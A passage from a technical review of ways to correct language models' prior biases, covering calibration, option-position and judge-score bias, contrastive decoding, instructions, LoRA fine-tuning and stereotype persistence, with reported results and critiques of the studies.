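Recent comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B mostly favour the later methods over contextual calibration, but no method is best on every task. *RBCorr* (2026) found that batch calibration usually raised accuracy more than contextual calibration did. The paper's own method, also called RBCorr, generally did best with two or three possible answers, and batch calibration did best with four. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that domain-context and batch calibration generally beat contextual calibration when the labels were of similar length. Both did poorly when some labels had several tokens, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A version of contextual calibration that adjusts for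 label length worked best on those tasks.

### Option letters and positions

On multiple-choice questions, models also prefer certain letters, such as A, or certain places in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on standard exams. When they moved every correct answer to option A, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and it fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 favoured C, and related models of different sizes often favoured different letters.

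To separate the effect of the letters from the effect of position, they first shuffled the letters, so that B could label any line of the list. For GPT-3.5, this barely changed how unevenly the model treated the letters. Removing the letters and asking for the answer's text removed most of the unevenness, so they concluded that the letters were the main cause. However, some models still clearly preferred certain positions, and removing the letters usually lowered accuracy.

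Later work shows that the balance between letter and position preferences depends on the task. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions, and moved the correct option through all four positions. A model that ignored the content of the options would pick each position at a fixed rate, so its accuracies for the four positions would add up to 100%. In this test, position mattered more than the letter. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote the questions themselves. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and removing the letters strengthened a preference for the first position.

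The method of Zheng and colleagues, PriDe, removes both preferences without having to separate them. It assumes that

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option next to it

The program gives the model the same question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once beside each letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability across these runs. The model's beliefs about the options contribute equally to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages is the model's preference among the letters.

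Suppose a question has two options and the correct one is labelled B. The model gives A a probability of 55.1%. When the options swap places, so that the correct one is labelled A, it gives A 64.7%. The odds for A are 1.23 and 1.83. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives odds of 1.5, which means the model prefers the labels 60% to 40% in favor of A. Dividing the first probabilities by these preferences gives 0.551 / 0.6 = 0.92 for A and 0.449 / 0.4 = 1.12 for B. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these give B 55%, so the corrected answer is B.

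Rotating the options for every question takes a lot of computation. PriDe rotates them for only 5% of the questions and uses the average preference it finds there to correct the answers to the rest. With four options, this takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times as much computation as asking each question once.

| Test | Accuracy gain and cost, PriDe | Accuracy gain and cost, rotating every question |
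|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 1.2 points, 1.15 times | 4.9 points, 4 times |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.3 points, 1.15 times | 5.7 points, 4 times |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 1.7 points, 1.2 times | 7.9 points, 5 times |

Rotating every question also averages four or five attempts at it, which reduces other errors, so removing the preference accounts for only part of the larger gain.

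Current models seem to have weaker preferences of this kind. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave frontier models three options in random order. On its questions about non-proliferation, the most uneven result was 38.7% for one position, compared with 33.3% for an even split. An uneven split can also have causes other than a preference for a position. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models chose among candidate answers to questions about videos, and GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to avoid option A on one test. Once the study corrected for the candidates the model had been offered, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the study still found a smaller effect of position on the strongest models.

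### Favourite scores of AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, for example on a scale from 0 to 5. Such a judge may favour certain numbers regardless of the text it grades. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures this prior by asking the judge for a random number in the same range and averaging each number's probability over ten wordings of the request. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the highest scores, Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 14B often chose 1.

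The correction for a score y is

B(y) = log(1 / number of scores) − log P(y when asked for a random number)

The method adds λ × B(y) to the logit of each score y and applies softmax. The strength λ is set using texts that people have already graded. If a judge asked for a random score from six options picks 5 half the time, then B(5) = log(0.167 / 0.5) = −1.10. This divides the weight of a 5 by three when λ = 1, and by about 1.7 when λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the method is the same as contextual calibration, except that it uses a request for a random number in place of "N/A".

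The final grade is the average of all the scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities. The table shows the rank correlations between the judges' grades and human grades, multiplied by 100. In this version, the request for a random number also included the grading instructions.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Five judges, no correction | Five judges, contextual calibration | Five judges, random numbers |
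|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 7.5 → 47.0 | 81.6 → 82.1 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 26.8 → 37.1 | 73.4 → 73.3 | 56.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| Coherence of summaries | 13.6 → 18.0 | 46.4 → 49.0 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Helpfulness of answers (alignment task) | 13.3 → 14.9 | 20.8 → 23.6 | 13.0 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

Llama alone accounts for about four fifths of the average gain on sentence similarity. Even after the correction, Llama was a much worse judge than uncorrected Qwen, so choosing a better judge would have helped far more than correcting Llama did.

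On the helpfulness task, most of the judges gave 3 to answers that people had given 4. These judges seldom chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor result to the models' limited ability. The result also suggests that the grade a judge tends to give can differ from the number it tends to pick at random, in which case the method measures the wrong preference.

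The correction strength, λ, is also hard to set. When the researchers raised its upper limit from 1 to 10, the average for summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4, because the best value for the texts used to choose λ was not the best for the others.

### Where calibration breaks down

Dividing by the prior treats all labels as equally likely, which is wrong when one label really is more common. Batch calibration is especially prone to this error. Suppose 90 of 100 emails are genuine and 10 are spam, and a model with no bias gives the genuine ones log-odds of 3 in favour of "genuine" and the spam −3. Batch calibration uses the average, 2.4, as the cut-off. If the next email has log-odds of 2, it has an 88% chance of being genuine, but the correction labels it spam.

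Someone who knows the true proportions can multiply by them after dividing by the model's preference. Asato and colleagues tested a method of this kind that adjusts a judge's scores towards the distribution of human scores. In all four tasks, it did slightly worse on average than no correction, so knowing the overall proportions is not enough if the estimate of the model's preference is poor.

The labels in the prompt can also be evidence about the new item's label. Many systems pick examples that resemble the new item, and similar items often share a label. If most of the chosen examples are negative, a lean towards "negative" is justified. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) warns that subtracting this lean can lower both accuracy and the model's confidence in the right label.

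A single correction may also fit some items poorly, because the preference can vary from one item to the next. Estimating it separately for each item can take too much computation, according to *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025). The full correction may also be too strong. With a prior weight of 0.4, within the range that Kawada and Kellis measured, the model's lean towards "positive" in the film review example would add only 0.34 to the log-odds, not the 0.85 measured with "N/A". Subtracting 0.34 from the review's log-odds of 0.41 would leave them just above zero, so the label would remain "positive". Zhou and colleagues used labelled data to set the strength of batch calibration, which raised average accuracy by one more point.

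All of these formulas need probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Zheng and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling 100 answers per question, but an unlikely option may never appear in the sample. Its estimated probability is then zero, which can't be used as a divisor.

Taking a majority vote across different option orders requires only the model's answers. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose the last of four options for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain of only two questions.

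Calibration is least able to correct an answer when the model reasons before giving it. If the model has already written that a review is positive, it may give that label a probability of 99%. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 leaves "positive" at about 98%, so the correction doesn't change the answer, even if a preference for "positive" shaped the reasoning. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* studied a related problem in models that fill in an answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Applying the correction during those steps repaired only 4 of 96 test conditions.

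Reasoning does not reliably remove the preference either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly position influenced the choices of four small models. Reasoning raised the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.17 to 2.63), Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and reversed its direction for Qwen3 8B. The models' choices also generally became more consistent, which can enlarge such an estimate even if position does not decide more of them. To correct a preference that acts during the reasoning, researchers would have to adjust the probabilities while the model is still writing.

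## Subtracting the prior while text is generated

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's probabilities at every token, so it can be used for free text as well as for fixed labels. The model predicts the next token twice, once with the evidence in its prompt and once without it. The program then favours the tokens that the evidence made more probable:

score(token) = p(with)^(1+α) / p(without)^α

Dividing each score by the total for all tokens gives probabilities. α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. In logits, the score is (1 + α) times the logit with the evidence minus α times the logit without it. Gong and colleagues used the same formula for internal vectors. Both predictions depend on what the model has written so far.

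Suppose a document says that the capital of France is London, and the user wants the document's answer. With these invented probabilities, ordinary decoding would choose Paris:

| | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the document | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Probability without the document | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Score at α = 0.5 | 0.42 | 2.53 |

After the correction, London has 86% (2.53 / 2.95) of the combined probability of the two. An α of 0.08 would have been just enough to put London ahead.

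The prior still influences the score under this formula. By Bayes' rule, p(with) is proportional to p(without) times how well the answer fits the document, so the score is proportional to p(without) × fit^(1+α). Applied to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the formula would therefore keep the whole prior and count the evidence 1 + α times. In the example, the prior favours Paris by 95 to 1, and the document shifts the odds towards London by a factor of 69, which is not quite enough to make London the more likely answer. Counting the same evidence one and a half times (α = 0.5) shifts the odds by a factor of about 570, which is enough.

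Real models often give their prior reduced weight even before the correction. If w is the prior weight from Kawada and Kellis's equation, the correction changes it to (1 + α) × w − α. When w is 0.4, an α of 0.5 leaves a weight of only 0.1. An α of 1 makes the weight −0.2, so the model would penalize answers for being likely under its prior.

### Nonsense tokens

Dividing by a tiny probability can produce a huge score. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of 0.001 with the document and one in ten billion without it. At α = 0.5 it scores 3.16 and beats London, although the model gave it a very low probability in both cases. At α = 1, it would beat London with any probability below about one in 16 million without the document.

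*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in Mistral-7B. As α rose towards 1, some of the model's answers turned into rows of underscores or scraps of web pages, such as copyright notices.

A plausibility cutoff prevents this by keeping only tokens that are reasonably likely with the evidence. *MACD* (2026), which applies contrastive decoding to videos, uses the condition

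p(with) ≥ β × highest p(with)

With β = 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 0.055, which keeps London and removes the nonsense token. The cutoff has to be applied to the original probabilities, before a token is chosen, because the nonsense token has a high score after the division. The cutoff can also remove a right answer. If London's original probability had been 0.05, the cutoff would have removed it whatever the value of α.

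### What to leave out of the second prediction

In *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), Shi, Han and colleagues introduced context-aware decoding, which gets its second prediction by giving the model the question without the document. In their example, a document listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but Meta's LLaMA still answered that the country had won two. They set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for documents that contradict the model.

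They tested the method on the original passages and on versions in which Longpre and colleagues had substituted the answers. In a third test, MemoTrap, they asked the model to give a well-known saying a new ending, such as finishing "Better late than" with "early".

| Model | Substituted answers | Original passages | New endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 14.7% → 29.0% | 29.4% → 35.5% | 28.4% → 41.0% |
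| LLaMA 30B | 9.6% → 37.7% | 23.8% → 34.0% | 25.8% → 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% → 77.1% | 85.5% → 82.5% | 82.0% → 88.7% |

The large gains came from models that had not been trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5 had that training and already followed most passages, so the method had less to correct. The method also made FLAN-T5 slightly worse on the original passages.

Prior-aware decoding removes the task description from the prompt instead of a document. *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) proposes it for prompts where a familiar pattern interferes with the task. For example, a model told to write the alphabet without the letter D may still write "D" after "A B C".

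They describe the model as a product of experts, meaning that it multiplies the predictions of two imaginary models. One follows the whole prompt, and the other only continues the familiar pattern:

p(model) ∝ p(task)^γ × p(pattern)^(1−γ)

Solving for p(task) gives the contrastive formula, with α = (1 − γ) / γ. The right α is 1 if the two experts have equal influence (γ = 0.5) and 2 if the pattern has twice the influence of the task. Nobody can observe p(pattern) directly, so the researchers estimate it by giving the same model only "A B C".

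Three of their four tasks come from a collection on which larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. In the first, the model must repeat a text that contains an instruction, without obeying it. In the second, it must continue a pattern such as A, B, A, B, A with anything except B. In the third, it must use a word in a new sense, for example after the prompt has swapped "lawful" and "unlawful". The fourth is their own and includes the alphabet example. These are the probabilities of a correct answer, without correction and at α = 2:

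| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Average of eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an instruction | 49.5% → 53.4% | 32.7% → 41.7% | 69.0% → 79.7% |
| Breaking a pattern | 3.2% → 24.8% | 4.1% → 46.5% | 8.0% → 22.7% |
| Using a redefined word | 55.9% → 78.3% | 56.8% → 83.6% | 57.1% → 73.0% |
| Changing a common sequence | 20.9% → 42.2% | 41.2% → 58.8% | 20.7% → 37.8% |

The correction helped in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. Douglas and colleagues report an average gain of 30 points, but the individual results in their table average about 15. On the first task, the larger Llama with the correction still did worse than the smaller one without it. In two of the three failures, the task description already had an unusually large effect on the model, so there may have been little influence from the prior to remove.

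The original form of contrastive decoding compares a large model with a small one. When Douglas and colleagues tried this on the same tasks, the typical gain almost disappeared. A small model differs from a large one in many ways besides its bias toward familiar patterns, so subtracting its predictions is a poor way to isolate that bias.

For questions about images, the second prediction usually comes from a degraded copy of the image. *CONCOR* (2026) describes visual contrastive decoding, which adds random noise to the image and asks the model the same question again. According to *MAD* (2026), degrading the image should greatly lower the score of a token that depends on it, while a token that comes from the prior should score about the same. At α = 0.5, a token with a logit of 5 for both versions of the image has a corrected logit of 5, while a token whose logit drops from 5 to 1 with the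 noisy image has a corrected logit of 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 7.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On one of the harder sets of questions, accuracy rose with the method from 75.5% to 80.0% for Qwen-VL, from 70.6% to 75.1% for InstructBLIP and from 75.1% to 76.1% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 recognized more of the objects that were there (88.8%, up from 79.2%), but the share of its "yes" answers that were right fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. It must therefore also have reported more absent objects, which is the mistake the method was meant to reduce.

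Adding noise to a picture of a five-legged dog might work well if it hides the extra leg but leaves the dog recognizable. But if the model barely uses what its image encoder has captured, as seemed to be the case for LLaVA-OneVision, its predictions with and without the noise will be nearly the same, and subtracting one from the other will change little.

*MACD* masks only selected objects and frames of a video. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) takes the second prediction from the network's earliest features, which contain little information from the picture.

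Removing a document can also change more than the evidence, because the prompt usually tells the model to use that document. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) therefore make two comparisons, one that replaces the passage with a passage from another question and one that replaces the instruction with its opposite. Replacing the passage typically changed the log-probability of the model's answer about 22 times as much as replacing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so they could give the instruction comparison twice the strength (1 instead of 0.5) with little harm to answers on ordinary questions.

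### Setting the strength token by token

A fixed α also changes answers that need no correction. If the document repeats what the model learned in training, the right answer is likely with or without the document, so the formula shifts probability towards other answers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was given a passage and asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics. It correctly answered "1960", but with context-aware decoding it replied that the answer was not provided.

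*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets α at each token to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. In the example about France, α would be about 0.21, and London would still be the most likely answer, with a probability of 64%.

They compared the methods on passages that contradicted Llama 3 70B and on passages that they had edited to match its own answers:

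| Method | Passage contradicts the model | Passage agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the harm but loses more than half of the gain. Across four models and six sets of questions, it scored 2.4 points higher on average than ordinary decoding.

*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) reports much larger gains with a method that also takes into account how confident each prediction is. With Llama 3 70B, it averaged 77.9% on six sets of questions, compared with 68.7% for AdaCAD and 66.5% for ordinary decoding. But when Jiang and colleagues ran CoCoA on four models, it did worse than ordinary decoding on all of them. With Llama 3 8B, it averaged 23.5%, compared with 35.4% for ordinary decoding.

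Jiang and colleagues also found that CoCoA's public code uses a fixed strength, equivalent to α = 0.5, while the published formula only mixes the two predictions. A mixture cannot make London more likely than Paris if Paris is more likely in both predictions, so it is hard to see how the published formula alone could have produced CoCoA's large gains on contradictory passages.

A difference between the two predictions doesn't show whether the document or the model is right. If the user in the example wanted the truth, contrastive decoding would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow α to be negative, which moves the answer back towards the prediction without the document. Their method, adaptive regime routing, makes α positive if the top token is more probable with the document than without it, and negative otherwise. The size of α again depends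 on the divergence. In the example, the top token has a probability of 0.55 with the document and 0.95 without it, so α would be about −0.21 and Paris would be the most probable answer, at 77%.

They tested this on facts that each model either reliably knew or reliably got wrong. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 13B:

| Method | Document right, model wrong | Document wrong, model right | Both right |
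|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.7% | 3.1% | 81.8% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 46.0% | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| AdaCAD | 77.3% | 2.0% | 76.8% |
| Adaptive regime routing | 83.3% | 22.1% | 85.2% |

Even without a correction, these models followed wrong documents almost every time, so contrastive decoding could hardly make their results on wrong documents worse. Adaptive regime routing recovered some of the correct answers but still got nearly four out of five wrong. Confidence is a weak guide to which source is right, because a document can make a model very sure of a false answer.

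Context-aware decoding scored low in the other two columns partly because an answer had to match the expected words exactly. At α = 1, Llama 3 8B correctly named Sudan as the country with the most pyramids but then kept copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) mostly avoids the subtraction. Its method uses the prediction made without the document if that prediction is confident and similar to the one made with it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the document if that one is confident. It contrasts the two only when neither condition is met, which happened for 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test, removing the contrast made almost no difference, so choosing between the predictions mattered more than subtracting one from the other.

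The choice was still difficult when a passage suggested a plausible wrong answer. In the same small test, such passages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and the method recovered only 2 points. In a related approach, *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether the document and the model conflict, and uses an adjustable α only if they do.

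### What the correction costs and when it cannot work

Every contrastive method needs at least one extra prediction per token. The extra work can be small if the second prompt is short, for example if it contains only the question. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens several methods processed on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. *Two Views, Two Strengths* used the same models and questions, so its results are comparable. The scores are out of 100 and mostly measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the right answer.

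| Method | Passages that contradict common knowledge | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Tao and Agrawal | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| *Two Views, Two Strengths* | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| *Accept or Repair* | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

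*Accept or Repair* did best by correcting fewer answers. It lets the model answer normally and keeps the answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding. The check suits these tests, where the right answer is usually a phrase from the passage, but it would be less useful for answers that require inference. It also accepts false answers copied from a wrong passage.

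With pictures, the second prediction takes more computation because the model has to process another image. *ClearSight* (2025) lists slow inference and less coherent text as the two main drawbacks of visual contrastive decoding. The text becomes less coherent because the subtracted prior also helps the model write fluently.

Like calibration, contrastive decoding needs access to the model's probabilities. Tao and Agrawal showed that unhelpful passages also mislead GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but they could not run any of the contrastive methods on those models.

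Sometimes the prompt makes no sense without the evidence. If a chat model answers the cipher prompt by pointing out that the coded word is missing, subtracting that reply will not reduce its preference for "infield". Douglas and colleagues kept the whole prompt and added an instruction to consider only the most recent instructions. The average gain was less than one point, but the method helped in all three cases where removing the task description had failed.

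Replacing the evidence may work better than removing it. On MemoTrap, Lee, Park and Lim raised accuracy from 66.0% to 69.1% by contrasting the original prompt with one that had no instruction, and to 72.0% by contrasting it with one that asked for a different ending. For the cipher, the equivalent would be to replace the coded word with another. The second prediction would then favour the new word's answer, so we might need to average over several replacement words.

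Written reasoning creates a further difficulty because it is also part of the input to the second prediction. Llama 3 had already listed the correct letters when it wrote "infield", so removing the coded word at that point would barely change the next prediction. To correct the last step, a researcher would have to remove the written letters from the second prediction's input as well.

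## Telling or training a model to rely less on its prior

Unlike calibration and contrastive decoding, an instruction needs no access to a model's probabilities. Fine-tuning needs access to the model's weights, but once the training is over the model answers in the usual way, with no extra predictions. Zhang and colleagues tried an instruction and fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B:

| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Acronyms | Cipher, shift of one |
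|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 12.8% | 31.9% |
| With an added instruction | 49.2% | 46.3% | 34.5% |
| LoRA on the whole model | 37.5% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| LoRA on the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The prompt ended with the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge". For ciphers, the instruction also included "on the output". Accuracy on counting and acronyms roughly quadrupled. On ciphers it rose by only 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so that gain may be due to chance.

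### What the instruction shows

The added words contain no information about letters or numbers, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 could already solve many of these problems and that its prior had been steering it away from the correct answers. The results support the claim about ability, because a model that couldn't count long lists would not reach 49% just by being asked to ignore its prior.

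They are weaker evidence about the cause of the errors. Zhang and colleagues report no control prompt, so the words about prior knowledge may not have caused the improvement. Any extra sentence might lead the model to write more before it answers, for instance by numbering the letters one at a time, and that alone would improve its counting. The cipher result fits this explanation, since the cipher prompt already told the model to decode one letter at a time, and prompting it to work more carefully would make little difference.

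As a simple control, researchers could ask the same questions but replace the instruction to rely less on the prior with "please answer as carefully as you can" or "rely on your prior knowledge", then compare the accuracy and length of the responses. If all three instructions helped equally, the improvement would not depend on what they mean.

It would also help to know which answers improved. A model told to distrust its prior might start avoiding round numbers, even when a list has exactly 30 letters. Only about a tenth of the lengths in the counting test are multiples of ten, so lower accuracy on those lengths would hardly change the average.

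On altered pictures, similar instructions added less than 3 points.

### Errors that survive a better prompt

An instruction can also replace the model's own idea of the task with the user's. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with toxic comments, because the right label depends on the definition. A definition written for online games may count any disruptive remark as toxic, while a definition of hate speech requires an attack on a group, such as a religious or ethnic one. The model's own idea of toxicity may match neither definition.

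They gave nine models 1,000 comments from each of five collections. At first the prompt only named the task. Later prompts added the collection's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. They then calculated

rescue rate = errors that the new prompt corrected / errors made with the first prompt

New prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors overall, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. They corrected 51.8% of the errors when the model's stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% when it was above 90%. Casanova and colleagues call this resistance of confident errors to correction "decision stickiness".

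With only two labels, a prompt that flipped answers at random would also correct some errors, so the rate means little without the number of right answers that the prompt made wrong. The study's averages allow a rough estimate of both. With the correct definition, the models changed 11.3% of their labels, and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. Per 100 comments, the definition must therefore have corrected about 6.5 labels and made about 4.8 right ones wrong. It corrected about a third of the original errors, but introduced nearly three new errors for every four it corrected.

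(The published error counts suggest that the 34.8% also covers prompts with a definition borrowed from another collection. Since the correct definition alone also comes out at about a third, this probably makes little difference.)

The definition seems to have moved the models' cut-off for calling a comment toxic more than it improved their judgement. A common measure of judgement is the chance that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. This was 86.8% without the definition and 86.4% with it.

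Definitions from the wrong collection had a similar effect. With narrow definitions, the share of comments the models labeled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and with the broadest ones it was 9 to 13 points too high. The models were following the definitions they were given. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a user could not have used it to detect a wrong definition.

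Correcting the models repeatedly did not help much either. Over three turns, Casanova and colleagues gave the models examples, then gave the correct definition, then asked them to reconsider. The share of corrected errors rose from 7.5% after the first turn to 18.7% after the third, but reached only 8.5% for confident errors. The models could see their earlier answers, which may have pulled their later answers towards the earlier ones, as in Zeng and Zhang's study.

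Some of these answers may count as errors only because people disagree about what is toxic. If the collection's labellers judged a comment oddly, a reasonable answer will be marked wrong however good the prompt is. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025 and had to answer in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning, so the rates may be different for current models.

Casanova and colleagues suggest choosing a model whose concept is already close to the user's. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label that collection more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between collections. The adjustment did not remove differences in general ability, so the correlation may arise because stronger models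 are better at both explaining and labelling.

### Training on answers that the test does not contain

The largest gains on Llama 3 came from LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, write the output of an adapted layer as

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, W₀ is an original matrix of weights, and A and B are new, much smaller matrices. A reduces the vector to a few numbers (eight in the Llama 3 experiments), and B expands them to full size again. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adds 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as the original matrix contains. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

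Zhang and colleagues again used a stratified split, so no test answer appeared in the training data. With one layer trained, Llama 3 got 72.3% of the held-out lengths and almost all the held-out words right.

Training the whole model was much less successful on counting, at 37.5%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The split may also have contributed, because training makes the held-out answers less likely, as happened with the probes. Counting has at most 100 possible answers, compared with thousands in the word tasks, so the held-out answers repeatedly lose to the same few alternatives. A change to only one early layer may have been less able to suppress particular answers.

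The single-layer figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers seem to have picked the best layer using the same questions they used to measure its accuracy. That could explain a few points, but not a 35-point gap.

### Whether Llama 3 already had the answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that such light training could only have brought out knowledge already in the model. The training was not so light, though, since they went through 2,000 to 8,000 sequences 50 times, which comes to 100,000 to 400,000 examples, counting repeats.

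These rules are also simple to learn. If the training words had seven letters, like those in the study's layer analysis, 2,000 of them would contain 14,000 letters, an average of more than 500 for each letter of the alphabet. The model could learn the whole cipher from them without ever seeing a test word, so the stratified split prevents it from memorizing answers but not from learning a procedure.

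Their second argument is that LoRA helped most where the prior does the most harm, as expected if training works mainly by removing the prior. It helped less with multiplying three-digit numbers and with writing a letter a given number of times, where all the right answers are rare strings and the prior should matter little.

But multiplication is also much harder to learn. A cipher takes one small step for each letter, while multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine smaller products and a lot of carrying. We would therefore expect a small gain even if training only taught skills. The researchers also used the wording of the multiplication questions that gave the untrained model its highest score, which left less room for improvement. Writing out letters is a better comparison because it is counting in reverse, but a fair test would match the tasks for both difficulty and starting accuracy.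 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training taught the model some of the task, since it improved performance on these other tasks too.

In the counting task, training removed Llama 3's peaks in accuracy at multiples of ten. Accuracy instead declined as the lists got longer, as it would for anyone who counts and occasionally makes mistakes.

Even the disappearance of the peak has two explanations. Suppose that the prior gives "30" a lead of 2.3 logits over "29", and that for a list of 29 letters the model's count favours "29" by only 1.4, so the model answers "30". If training removes the prior, "29" wins by 1.4. If training leaves the prior alone but makes the count more precise, so that it favours "29" by 4.6, then "29" wins by 2.3.

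Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking the trained model to guess the length before showing it any letters. A model that had only learned to count better would still guess round numbers.

They could also measure how quickly the model learns. If it already has the answers, a few dozen examples might be enough, and training on acronyms might improve its counting too. If it is learning a skill, accuracy should rise gradually and only on the task it is trained on.

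For now, Llama 3's accuracy with the instruction, nearly half in both counting and acronyms, is the best guide to what it could already do in those tasks. For ciphers, the model's written steps would be a better guide, since they can contain the right answer even when the final answer is wrong, as in the "infield" error. Counting how often every letter in the steps was correct would show how many of the errors arose in the last step.

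### What ordinary post-training leaves in place

Developers fine-tune every chat model before they release it, which could weaken unwanted preferences from pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checked this for social stereotypes, using more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in their training.

Their tests compare pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply in the first 6.8% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills. It changed little during the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

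The stereotypes seem to come from the same word statistics as the rest of the model's language. Yahia and colleagues measured how much more often each sentence's key words occurred together in a sample of the training text than expected by chance. The more these co-occurrences favored the stereotype, the more strongly models tended to prefer it, and this relationship was already statistically significant after 2,000 training steps.

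They also looked inside three small models before and after post-training. They disrupted the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference, then restored one internal vector at a time to see which ones brought it back. Vectors swapped between the original and post-trained versions of a model worked about as well as each version's own. Post-training had therefore kept much the same internal mechanism. The preferences changed modestly in strength, with no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, the strength rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

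Yahia and colleagues found that general post-training leaves these preferences mostly intact. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence does not establish this, because they did not fine-tune any model to remove the preferences. Changing the pretraining data was not a simple fix either. Across 25 data mixtures, the models had similar bias profiles. Leaving out text from Reddit, a discussion site, brought the gender scores closer to 50%, but raised the race scores on one test and lowered them on the other.

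The tests also measure the probabilities of whole sentences, and a chat model may answer a question fairly while still assigning the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

### Correcting a forecast too far

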